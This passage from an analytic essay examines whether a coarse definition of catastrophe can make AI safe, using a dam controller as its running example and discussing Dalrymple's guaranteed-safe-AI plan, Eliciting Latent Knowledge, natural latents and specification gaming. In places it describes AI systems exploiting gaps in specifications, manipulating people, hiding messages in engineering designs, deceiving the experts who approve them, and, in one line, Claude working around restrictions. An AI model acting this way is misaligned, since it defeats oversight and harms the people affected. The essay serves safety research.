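A definition can also lose its meaning when the world model improves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of its model, or ontology. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

Suppose the dam's first model gives the lake a single water level. A better model gives the height at every point, because wind can push water towards one end. "The level exceeds 95 metres" could now refer to the average height, the height at the gauge, the height at the wall or the highest point. All four are the same on a calm day, so years of calm data cannot show which one the drafters meant. In a storm that raises the water at the wall by a metre, whether the predicate marks the trajectory depends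 on which height is used.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal by comparing how the two models behave. He looks for a map $\varphi$ that assigns to each new state $t$ a probability distribution over old states $s$. A good map gives nearly the same answer whether the agent translates a state and then predicts what follows, or predicts first and then translates. If $C(s)$ is 1 for marked states and 0 for the others, the translated predicate is

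$$C'(t) = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid t)\, C(s).$$

The result can lie between 0 and 1, so a yes-or-no condition may become "30 per cent catastrophic". A cautious drafter could mark every state with a value above 0 as catastrophic, though this would forbid more.

The map depends only on how states behave, but people may care about something else. In a discussion of David Dalrymple's plan, a commenter imagined tiny machines that take the whole world apart, record how it was, and use the records in a complicated calculation. If this reproduced what everybody would have done, such a map might translate the calculation as billions of living people. Whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends on whether the simulated people count, and comparing the models can't settle that.

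### The diamond and the camera

The drafters know what each variable in the lake model stands for, but a neural network trained to predict the world has no variable labelled "human" and may not even contain the information such a variable would hold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a learned internal state is only a summary of past observations, kept because it is useful for some task. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting a reward and still differ in something that determines whether an action is safe.

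Even if the world model contains the information that the definition needs, someone still has to find it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that controls the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will record after each possible sequence of actions, and another part picks a sequence after which the diamond still appears to be there. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the system would rate a plan that allows this as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe.

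The predicting network may internally represent that the diamond is gone. So the three researchers want to train a "reporter", a second network that reads the first one's internal state and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for cases they understand. At least two reporters would then get every training question right. One translates what the predicting network represents, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the camera misleads people, and people cannot supply correct answers for those cases.

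Choosing the simpler reporter is not safe, because translating from a network that models the world very differently from people may be complicated, while imitating a person's mistakes could be comparatively simple. A learned definition of catastrophe faces the same difficulty with the theories that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues consider, in which "harm" means either actual harm or recorded harm.

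### Errors that a coarse definition can absorb

A coarse definition helps because it has fewer terms that could refer to the wrong thing. If each term independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one term was wrong would be about 4 per cent for a definition with 4 terms and about 87 per cent for one with 200.

A coarse predicate also tolerates small errors in its terms. Suppose it marks any year in which the number of living people falls by more than a billion. Doctors and philosophers disagree about when life begins and ends, but misclassifying 1 per cent of the world's population would change the count by only about 80 million. Similarly, if the dam's gauge reads two metres too low, a 95-metre limit still keeps the water to 97 metres, below the top of the wall.

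However, a safety margin helps only if the error has a limit. A gauge stuck at 90 metres will show 90 metres during a flood, and setting the dam's limit below 90 would make the dam unusable, because the gauge would always read above it. If "living people" in the model refers to entries in population registers, a planner could avoid what the definition counts as a catastrophe by protecting the registers instead of the people. A detailed definition with hundreds of conditions might still work if one failed, because the others would mark most disasters, but a coarse definition has almost nothing left to mark them with if "person" refers to the wrong thing.

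The drafters can join several readings of a term with "or", so that the definition works as long as at least one reading is right. For the lake, they could mark a trajectory if any of the four heights exceeds 95 metres. For the vault, they could mark every trajectory on which the diamond leaves or anything comes between it and the camera, although somebody would still have to define "anything that misleads the camera".

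Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. This damages a cautious definition less than an exact one, because the drafters can mark every case they recognise as unclear, though this does not help with the cases they fail to recognise. Young prefers safety limits that physical devices enforce whatever the software does. At the dam, the builders could make the gates too small to release a dangerous flood. This protection would not depend on any variable in the controller, but the builders would still have to know how much water is dangerous.

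### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson, who thinks we are far from being able to predict a new virus's effects on people, also objects more generally to guaranteed safe AI. A proof derives conclusions from rules about symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules, and nobody can measure the starting state of a human body or a city in enough detail to apply them. He concludes that a proof can at best cover a rough approximation of what an AI system will do over a short period.

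Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that certain faults could not occur inside the landing software. The tool did not guarantee that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If those figures are right, flawless software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

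He also asks how the buyer of a machine with a safety proof could know that the proof describes that particular machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine it runs on at all.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They propose building up from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof and a way to reveal tampering. This could make a chip's description match the chip more closely, but inspectors would still have to check that the factory made what the proof describes.

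They answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather rely on testing. But Dickson is right that $E$ is never a theorem, and an explicit assumption can still be wrong, as the landing rule at Warsaw was. His examples show that proofs about physical outcomes depend on assumptions, but they don't show that those assumptions are always too doubtful for the proofs to be useful.

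### Six levels of world model

Terms are harder to attach to the world in some kinds of model than in others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The table adds what a term such as "person" would refer to at each level.

| Level | World model | What "person" refers to | How the reference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Nothing, since there are no modelled states | Nobody can state the definition over outcomes |
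| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Whatever a second network finds in its internal state | It may find what looks like a person to a camera |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | A variable in each generated model | The variable may mean different things in different models |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | A variable whose meaning the experts have checked | The experts may misunderstand it |
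| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | A set of physical states | It may be the wrong set |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing outside the system itself | The definition cannot protect people directly |

The problem is worst at level 1, where nobody chose or can read the variables. Level 2 is better if the generated models use recognisable parts, but a match with known science does not cover concepts science has never defined.

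Jackson's formula shows why the problem disappears at level 5. If $R$ has to follow from $E$ and $S$ whatever the environment is like, it has to follow from $S$ alone, so it can concern only what the machine does with its own signals and switches. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this level for sensors, but consider such rigour impossible for social phenomena.

The world model in Dalrymple's plan would have included formal relations between its levels of description, from quantum chemistry upwards, so a drafter could write "drinking water" and trace the term down to molecules. Dalrymple expected physical phenomena to stay the same even if AI changed the world dramatically, so terms based on them would keep their meaning. He also conceded that most of the difficulty of specifying a catastrophe lies in connecting human concepts with physical causes.

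The plan looks promising for quantities such as temperature or the amount of oxygen in the air, but less convincing for "consent" or "control", which depend on what people understand and intend. Physics also leaves out facts about particular things. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical change could not determine whether a molecule is poisonous without information about human cells.

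An audit can find some of the remaining mistakes, though Jackson describes a habit that makes this harder. When a description has no recognition rules, readers guess what each term means. If a statement then seems wrong, they change their guess when they should reject the statement. An expert could easily do the same with a variable called "person" in a model that an AI system wrote. Auditors would learn more by deciding whether the term applies to concrete states, including strange ones, before they look at the model's answer.

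### Concepts that different learners share

A more hopeful idea is that any good model of the world will contain many of the concepts that people use, because the world makes them useful. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of this for two learners that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. It gives conditions under which one learner's latent must be a function of the other's, and so can be translated.

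Take two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the readings of two gauges at opposite ends of the lake. In the simplest case, the theorem needs two conditions:

- **Redundancy.** The first learner's latent $\Lambda_A$ can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.
- **Mediation.** Given the second learner's latent $\Lambda_B$, the two observations are independent, so $\Lambda_B$ accounts for everything they have in common.

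Then $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$. Once $\Lambda_B$ is fixed, the two readings are independent, but each still determines $\Lambda_A$. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so $\Lambda_A$ must be constant when $\Lambda_B$ is fixed. If the first learner's model uses the lake's level, the second learner's model must contain something that determines that level, even if the model looks completely different. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called natural.

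The result also survives small errors. In this simple case, the rules of information theory give

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2).$$

The left side measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who knows the second learner's concept would still be about the first learner's. The terms on the right measure how far each condition fails. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions guarantee a translation.

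"Person" may come close to satisfying the conditions, because people can recognise a person from a face, a voice or a footprint. "Harm" seems less likely to, since a wound alone may not reveal whether a surgeon or an attacker made it. The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists, so an engineer with a billion-parameter network still has to find it.

The bound is also an average, which is a serious limitation for catastrophes. A translation of "alive" that is wrong in one case in 10,000 adds at most about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty, so even a very tight bound would allow the translation to fail in exactly the rare situations that the predicate is meant to identify.

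Experiments have tested a broader but weaker claim than the theorem, that learners converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained on text with networks trained on images by checking whether they treat the same items as similar. Agreement grew as the language models became more capable, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. That score could come from a shared core of concepts or from just a few broad similarities, and it does not show whether the networks share the concept "person".

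The theorem also assumes that both learners agree about the observations they will see, but a planner can create observations that neither has seen before. In the vault, the video normally shows whether the diamond is there, so the redundancy condition nearly holds. Once someone puts a picture in front of the camera, the video no longer determines where the diamond is, and the theorem does not guarantee that the translation still works.

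## Can an AI system satisfy the definition and still cause a disaster?

Suppose the gauge is accurate and every term in the dam's definition, including "the level exceeds 95 metres", means what the engineers think it means. The software can still flood the town, because the definition does not mention the river below the dam.

The software maximises electricity, and the turbines produce more when the lake is high. A large storm will arrive in five days, so the software has to release water to make room for it. It can let 400 cubic metres per second through the gates for all five days, which the town's embankments can hold. Or it can keep the lake full until the last day and then release 2,000 cubic metres per second, which would flood the town. Both plans release the same amount of water and keep the lake below 95 metres, so the verifier approves both. The software picks the second because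 it produces more electricity.

### Why search makes gaps matter

Suppose only one in a million of the plans the definition permits exploits a gap like this. A permitted plan picked at random would almost never be one of them. A planner that examines ten million permitted plans has about a 99.995 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Plans that exploit a gap often score better than the rest, because protecting the town takes resources and these plans ignore the town. The permitted plans with the highest scores are therefore the ones most likely to exploit a gap. If such plans scored no better than the rest, the best of the ten million plans would have only a one in a million chance of exploiting one.

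Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, calls a related pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid a harmful plan but keep whatever made it score well, the system will tend to choose the most similar plan that is still allowed. For example, if the engineers limit the dam's release to 500 cubic metres per second, the software may release 490 while a tributary below the dam is in flood, and the combined flow submerges the town.

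The engineers would do better to limit the river's height in the town, which rules out every way of flooding the town. But to limit the harm itself, somebody has to know what the harm is and how to describe it.

### A theorem about omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a goal leaves out something of value. In its model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of numbers, one for each thing a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with each number. Resources are limited, so only states with $G(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $G$ is also continuous and rises with each number. Each number $s_k$ has a lowest possible value $b_k$.

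The person scores a robot on only some of the numbers, and the score rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually, and its score approaches the highest possible value.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted number ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could increase its score by lowering that number slightly and using the freed resources to raise a number that counts.

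Their example is a website that recommends content. The four numbers are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, utility is 20. A robot that maximises only the first two raises each to about 7.1 and lowers the others to 0, so utility falls to about 14.

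The second theorem says when the damage has no limit. It assumes that the set

$$\{s : G(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact for every level of utility $u$. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. Then for every $u$, however low, the robot eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that at least one omitted number can fall far enough. The assumption is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete score that the robot can maximise without this result.

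The proofs don't directly apply to a condition that a system has to meet, because they require a score that keeps rising. A system that already meets the condition gains nothing by sacrificing something else.

But the dam's software also maximises electricity. The condition only limits the level of the lake, and the town appears in neither the condition nor the score. The reasoning behind the first theorem therefore applies to the town, and the software will sacrifice the town's safety for more electricity whenever it can do so while keeping the lake below 95 metres.

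The pressure also returns if a system tries to maximise the probability of a condition, since it can nearly always raise 99 per cent to 99.9 by gaining more control over the world. David Dalrymple would therefore cap the probability that counts towards the score, for example at 98 per cent, and give the system limited tasks. If the dam's software needs to produce only a fixed amount of electricity, it no longer has a reason to prefer the flood, but it has no reason to avoid it either, so the first adequate plan it finds may still drown the town.

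Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. One is for the robot to keep every omitted number constant, so that a suitable score rises only when utility does. They admit that this is hard when the set of numbers is large and unknown. The other is for the person to keep replacing the score with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement over short steps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

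Dalrymple's plan includes something similar to each remedy. It penalises departures from the course the world would have taken without powerful AI, and it uses time limits so that people can regularly change the goal. Both measures depend on people still being able to judge what is happening to them.

### Persuasion that drives people insane

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked Dalrymple about a catastrophe in which AI-powered propaganda makes everybody "effectively insane". Such propaganda need not push any physical quantity past a limit. To rule it out, a definition would have to distinguish it from teaching and honest argument, which also change people's minds. Dai doubts that anybody can do this without working out which arguments are right, and that could require the full account of human values that a coarse definition was meant to avoid.

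Simple substitutes don't work well. A limit on how much people's beliefs may change would forbid education. A rule that people must approve of the change afterwards would allow any manipulation that succeeds, because its victims approve. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a predicate could refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. This is more promising, but the world model would then have to predict how wise people respond to arguments, and a planner could use the same model to find arguments that mislead them.

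A coarse definition could still cover the most extreme manipulation. For example, it could set a limit on how far a system may reduce people's ability to feed themselves or look after their children. That limit would not cover manipulation that leaves people going to work as usual but believing whatever suits the system's owner.

Dalrymple's main reply is to give the system no opportunity to persuade anyone. The planner may provide only arguments that its plan meets the specification, so the people approving it never see arguments from the planner about what is good. This protects them during approval, but the plan then has to operate among other people, perhaps for years.

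He therefore also wants the world model to make few assumptions about human behaviour. For any message, the model would allow many different reactions. A plan that relies on a speech to win over voters would fail under some of these reactions, so the planner would have to find one that works whether or not the speech persuades them.

This agnosticism is also meant to fix a flaw in the penalty for changing the course of the world. On its own, the penalty would give the system a reason to control people to keep them on their expected course. Dalrymple argues that if the model leaves human behaviour very uncertain, the system can best keep departures from that course small by leaving people alone.

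Dai asked how he would define a departure. Any useful plan has countless side effects on the future, so the penalty must allow these while still ruling out propaganda. Another participant suggested a system might not need propaganda if AI already ran most of the economy, but conceded that some interference with people's values was inevitable.

The agnostic model makes it harder for the planner to target people's minds, but it also prevents the verifier from proving that their minds are safe, because a model that allows every reaction to a message must allow insanity. Dalrymple's measure may make mass manipulation less likely, but the catastrophe predicate still doesn't count it as a catastrophe.

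The safety guarantee also depends on the operators' good intentions. Dalrymple acknowledges that somebody could replace the agnostic model with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy could then manipulate people and still have a valid proof.

He also proposed restricting communication. For example, a fleet of robots that install solar panels would talk to people only through a highly structured script. More generally, he thought that very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people had agreed on beforehand. A critic replied that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, so this restriction gives less assurance than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

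An AI system could cause a disaster indirectly by hiding messages in engineering designs. If a design contains 1,000 places where either of two screws would work equally well, the choice of screws can encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Dalrymple would penalise needless complexity and biased choices between equally good designs, so that the choice of screws would be close to random and carry no message. The critic pointed out that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, which adds no complexity. Dalrymple agreed that the idea needed testing and hoped to fund an experiment by the end of 2025.

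In the same discussion, he made the larger concession that general-purpose chatbots at or above human level would probably not be safe until somebody had solved the full problem of human values, because they influence people in so many ways. So even the main advocate of coarse definitions did not expect such a definition to be enough for one of the most common uses of AI.

### A world taken apart and recorded

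Even if every term refers correctly, it remains hard to classify the case where tiny machines take the whole world apart and use records of it in a calculation, because the calculation might contain billions of people with good lives or nobody at all. A definition could rule out much of the future's value by forbidding this, or let everybody die for nothing by permitting it.

A coarse definition can handle destructive mind uploading better than it handles persuasion. The drafters can forbid machines from taking living people apart, regardless of what happens to the records made of them. If later generations decide they want to live inside computers, they can change the rule, so the downside is mostly a delay.

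Minds that a system creates are a harder case when no one outside the system is harmed. A planner might run detailed simulations of people to predict their behaviour, and the simulated people might suffer. A definition that counts only biological humans would miss this suffering, but counting every computation that might conceivably be conscious could forbid a great deal of ordinary computing.

### Losing influence without a single marked event

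*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Nora Ammann of ARIA and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that needs no malicious system and no sudden takeover.

They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. By their figures, about 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, people lose wages, and with them influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

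The economy may grow quickly throughout, which would hide the change. People might remain rich while losing control over the future, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them.

It is difficult to say which event in this story a predicate should mark. It could mark any year in which labour receives less than 20 per cent of national income. But it would then include a world where people live well on public payments and still govern themselves, and exclude one where most people have jobs but their votes no longer matter.

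A better test might be whether people could still change course, for example whether an elected government could switch off half the country's AI systems within a month without causing a famine. To check this, the verifier would have to examine events that may never happen, as it does for causal harm. The drafters would also have to replace "permanent" with a number of years.

Even a good predicate might fail if people verify AI systems one at a time. Suppose 10,000 systems each remove 0.01 per cent of the influence that people have today. Each system would stay under a limit of 0.1 per cent, but together they would remove all of that influence. Somebody would have to limit the total across the whole economy, as the American nuclear regulator limits the total effect of changes to a single plant. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions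 is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this loss of influence.

The gradual disempowerment scenario is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of AI risk and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions more time to adapt, but a definition meant to be sufficient for survival has to cover gradual disempowerment as long as it remains a realistic possibility.

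### Harm that begins after the guarantee expires

Suppose the dam's guarantee covers one calendar year. On 31 December the lake stands at 94.9 metres, and a storm arrives the next morning. The software has met its specification, but the dam is about to overflow. The specification also omits the state of the world after the deadline, so the software can sacrifice it to generate more electricity before then.

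Dalrymple has good reasons for wanting a time limit. An agent whose goal ends after a short period gains little from schemes to acquire power that would take longer to produce results. A limit also lets people change the goal regularly, provided that the definition has kept most of them, in his words, "physically and mentally intact". A critic objected that a time-bounded goal seems to give up any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

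The engineers can repair this at the dam by adding a condition on the final state. Let $T$ be the deadline, $s_T$ the state at that moment, and $R$ the set of recoverable states, from which a back-up controller can prevent a catastrophe. The specification then becomes

$$P(\text{no marked state up to } T, \text{ and } s_T \in R) \;\ge\; 1-\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the tolerated risk. The software would have to hand over the lake at, say, below 92 metres, a level from which the proven controller can keep it safe for as long as the river behaves as modelled.

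Nobody knows how to write down $R$ for humanity. It would have to exclude a dormant pathogen, a hidden copy of a hostile AI system, and an economy that people can no longer run. In each case, every marked quantity could still be normal on the last day.

A commenter made a similar point about Dalrymple's hope of buying time, arguing that an unfriendly AI system can wait too. They suggested that the protective system might block every other powerful AI unless human experts had approved it with a cryptographic signature. This would stop unapproved systems even if they waited, but it would not stop a system that had deceived the experts into signing.

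### What AI systems do with imperfect statements

Mathematics gives unusually clear evidence about gaps because its terms are exact and other people can check the results. The best examples come from a collection of more than 1,100 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems that were listed as open. Human mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of its answers, all written in ordinary mathematical language. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those solved the problem Erdős apparently meant. The other 50, or 79 per cent of the correct answers, solved a different and often trivial problem.

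Most of these misreadings arose because nobody had told the system which conventions the website used, so they are not evidence of deliberate cheating. The unintended versions of the problems still made up most of the successes, because they were often easy while the intended problems were mostly too hard for the system. For the same reason, a planner that has to satisfy a safety definition could find the unintended solutions first.

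Formal proofs have the same weakness. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was correct. The proof was valid, but Erdős had also asked a harder version of the question, which remained open.

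A vague question can cause similar trouble. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the AI system Aristotle first proved one interpretation of a question whose intended meaning was unclear. Two days later, after work by another AI system, Aristotle produced a proof that mathematicians accepted as a full solution.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI agent disproved Erdős problem 741 under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. The same agent resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems, but unambiguously settled only four of the seven problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes the general point that an accepted proof of a weakened formal statement does not by itself settle the intended conjecture.

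Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker designed to withstand cheating. It rejects a proof if the AI system has changed the statement, redefined one of its terms or assumed the result. But it cannot check whether the original statement was formalized correctly, so Bloom personally reviewed the statements that AI had translated into Lean.

Careful review of formal statements can work. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library of 7,559 Lean statements. Several recent breakthroughs, including OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, were checked against statements that the library's contributors had written beforehand. The statement used for that proof follows a precise official description of the problem, but no such description exists for a catastrophe.

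There is similar evidence from systems acting outside mathematics: Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### Finding gaps before the planner does

The same ability to find gaps can help the drafters. Contributors to the *Formal Conjectures* library regularly use AI provers to try to prove and disprove its statements. When a prover succeeds, a person examines the result and most often finds an error in the statement. Together with human review, this has helped them fix 291 faulty statements. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) also reports that an AI prover found several faulty statements in the literature.

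Dalrymple similarly wants the drafters of a catastrophe predicate to use AI to search for disasters that a draft permits. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest asking for cases on which two candidate definitions disagree. At the dam, comparing "the lake stays below 95 metres" with "the river in the town stays below 4 metres" would immediately turn up the case in which water released through the gates floods the town. The drafters could then decide which verdict was right.

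They could also estimate how many gaps remain. Suppose one search finds 40 gaps and a second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. If the searches are independent and every gap is equally easy to find, the first search found about 80 per cent of all the gaps (24 out of 30), so there are about 50 in total. The two searches found 46 between them, so about four remain.

The gaps in the definition that testing misses are probably the hardest to find, and a planner more capable than the AI systems used for testing may find them. Testing also relies on people to recognise disasters. They would recognise a flooded town at once, but might approve of a future in which everybody had come to agree with the AI system.

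Using several definitions at once helps if their drafters make different mistakes. If three definitions each miss 10 per cent of possible disasters independently, only 0.1 per cent escape all three. But if nobody has imagined 2 per cent of possible disasters, every definition misses those, and adding more definitions can't bring the combined miss rate below 2 per cent.

Independent drafters can also copy the same error from a shared source. Feng and colleagues found that the published wording of Erdős problem 75 matched one of Erdős's own papers, but Erdős had stated the problem wrongly there. Ten people independently translating that wording into Lean would all have formalized the wrong problem. Definitions of catastrophe might similarly share an assumption, such as that a disaster has to involve deaths.

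A definition can mention fewer things when the system's task is narrow. A system that only searches for mathematical proofs, and can only add checked results to a library, has few ways to cause a disaster such as a flood. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a system for automating verification. The solar-panel robots can affect more of the world, but their designers could still list most of what they affect. Giving a system a narrow task is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, because a system with limited reach leaves most of what the definition omits unchanged.

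The restriction has to cover what the system can do, as well as what its instructions mention. Software with the narrow task of controlling a dam can still flood a town. If thousands of narrow systems each take over one harmless job, people may lose their influence over the economy just as they would to a single general system. Dalrymple also concedes that tasks like installing solar panels may not end the period in which somebody else's AI could cause a catastrophe.

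## Can a system bound by a conservative definition still do useful work?

The engineers at the dam could close most of the gaps in their definition by forbidding more. Suppose they lower the lake's maximum permitted level from 95 metres to 50. A lake that low holds too little water to flood the town, either over the wall or through the gates.

Keeping the lake below 50 metres also means producing no electricity, because the pipes that feed the turbines start at 60 metres. Lowering the limit from 95 to 90 metres would reduce output by only about 8 per cent if the turbines stand at 30 metres, since water yields energy in proportion to the height it falls. With a 50-metre limit, a large flood may also fill the lake past the limit even with every gate open. The verifier would then reject every controller, including one that does nothing, because none could satisfy the rule.

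In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic told David Dalrymple to expect one of two results from a system that has to act cautiously under many possible definitions of safety at once. The system would either do nothing or hold the world on whichever path looks least harmful. That path need not be pleasant, because the definitions cover only harm, not what makes life good. At the dam, software that held the world on such a path might stop the town from ever changing, since each new house on the flood plain adds a little risk.

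Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for such a system to fail. He thought it would hold the world on a single path only if its designers handled causation or decision theory differently than he hoped. His plan includes several measures against these failures.

### Disasters that happen anyway

Suppose an AI system runs a dam in a world with a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that counts as a catastrophe. Dalrymple's example of a reasonable limit is one catastrophic event per millennium, or about 0.1 per cent a year. The system could not meet that limit however well it ran the dam, because it cannot prevent pandemics.

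The cure is the temporary rule that Dalrymple proposed as davidad, which counts only the risk that the system adds. The condition becomes

$$P(C \mid \text{system}) - P(C \mid \text{no system}) \;\le\; \beta,$$

where $C$ is the set of marked trajectories and $\beta$ is the tolerated risk. Doing nothing adds nothing, so at least one plan always passes.

If the world model contains a credal set, the verifier has to make this comparison separately for each member of the set. Suppose one hydrologist puts next year's risk of overflow at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and a new controller changes neither figure. A verifier that subtracted the lowest risk without the controller from the highest risk with it would calculate that the controller might add 4 percentage points to the risk.

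As with causal harm, the verdict can depend on the default the modellers choose, which here is what they take "no system" to mean. If software leaves a dam's gates shut in a storm, it adds no risk compared with leaving the dam unattended, but a great deal compared with having a competent human operator.

A limit on the difference also lets a plan trade one disaster for another, such as by removing a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war and creating a 5 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic. The drafters could rule this out by limiting the probability of a catastrophe that would not have happened without the system. But if that limit were 0.1 per cent, it would rule out a plan that removes a 5 per cent risk and adds a new one of 0.2 per cent, even though the plan makes everybody much safer.

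### Stopping at 98 per cent

Suppose the software's task is to keep the town supplied with water through a dry summer, and the engineers score each plan by its probability of success.

| Plan | Probability of success | Score capped at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Run the dam carefully | 98.3% | 98% |
| Also take over two reservoirs upstream | 99.2% | 98% |
| Also take over the region's farms and police | 99.9% | 98% |

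Without a cap, the software chooses the third plan. With Dalrymple's cap of 98 per cent, all three plans score the same, so taking over the farms does not raise the score.

It has no reason to leave them alone either, so the designers need a second criterion to break the tie. The cap also has to be low enough for a modest plan to reach. If a drought reduces the first plan's chance of success to 96 per cent and the second's to 97.5, but the third still reaches 98, the software again has a reason to choose the third. A cap of 95 per cent would remove that reason, but the software could then choose a plan that leaves the town without water one summer in 20.

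When the score is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, a cap on it means little without a time period. A 98 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 20 years corresponds to about one catastrophe every thousand years, while a 98 per cent chance each year gives a 64 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 50 years. Once a plan reaches the cap, adding a cheap alarm that would halve the remaining risk does not raise its score.

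Cautious world models make the cap harder to reach. If the modellers refuse to predict how much water the farmers will use, careful management of the dam may have only an 80 per cent chance of success in the worst case. The system could remove that uncertainty by taking over the farms. The cap therefore works best for tasks whose success depends little on what people do.

### Leaving people alone

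Dalrymple's second criterion is his penalty for departing from the status quo, which by itself would reward controlling people.

Suppose 1,000 farmers live below the dam, and the model predicts that without the software they would all grow rice. The software makes electricity cheaper, so 200 of them buy electric pumps and switch to maize. The penalty counts these 200 as a departure from the prediction. The software can avoid the penalty by pressuring them or lying to them so that they grow rice.

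Dalrymple's remedy is to model human choices with Knightian uncertainty. The model then also includes the possibility that the farmers would have grown maize anyway, and the software has to keep the departure small in the worst case.

| What the software does | Departure if they would have grown rice | Departure if they would have grown maize | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the farmers alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
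| Makes them all grow rice | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Leaving them alone is now better, because software that doesn't know what people would have chosen cannot force them to choose it.

This works only because the model still predicts fairly precisely how the farmers will react to cheap electricity. If that prediction were as uncertain as the model's account of what people want, it would have to include the possibility that all 1,000 switch crops. Leaving the farmers alone would then also have a worst case of 1,000, and the software could avoid the penalty only by not producing the cheap electricity. The modellers therefore have to leave what people want very uncertain while predicting fairly precisely how the system's work will affect them. They may manage this for pumps, but it is harder for a technology that changes how people live.

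A commenter suggested calculating the score as if the farmers had grown whatever they would have grown in the status quo. Their actual choices would not affect the score, so the software would have no incentive to change or preserve them. But the designers would have to list every variable to treat this way, and the software would have no reason to avoid ruining the farmers by accident.

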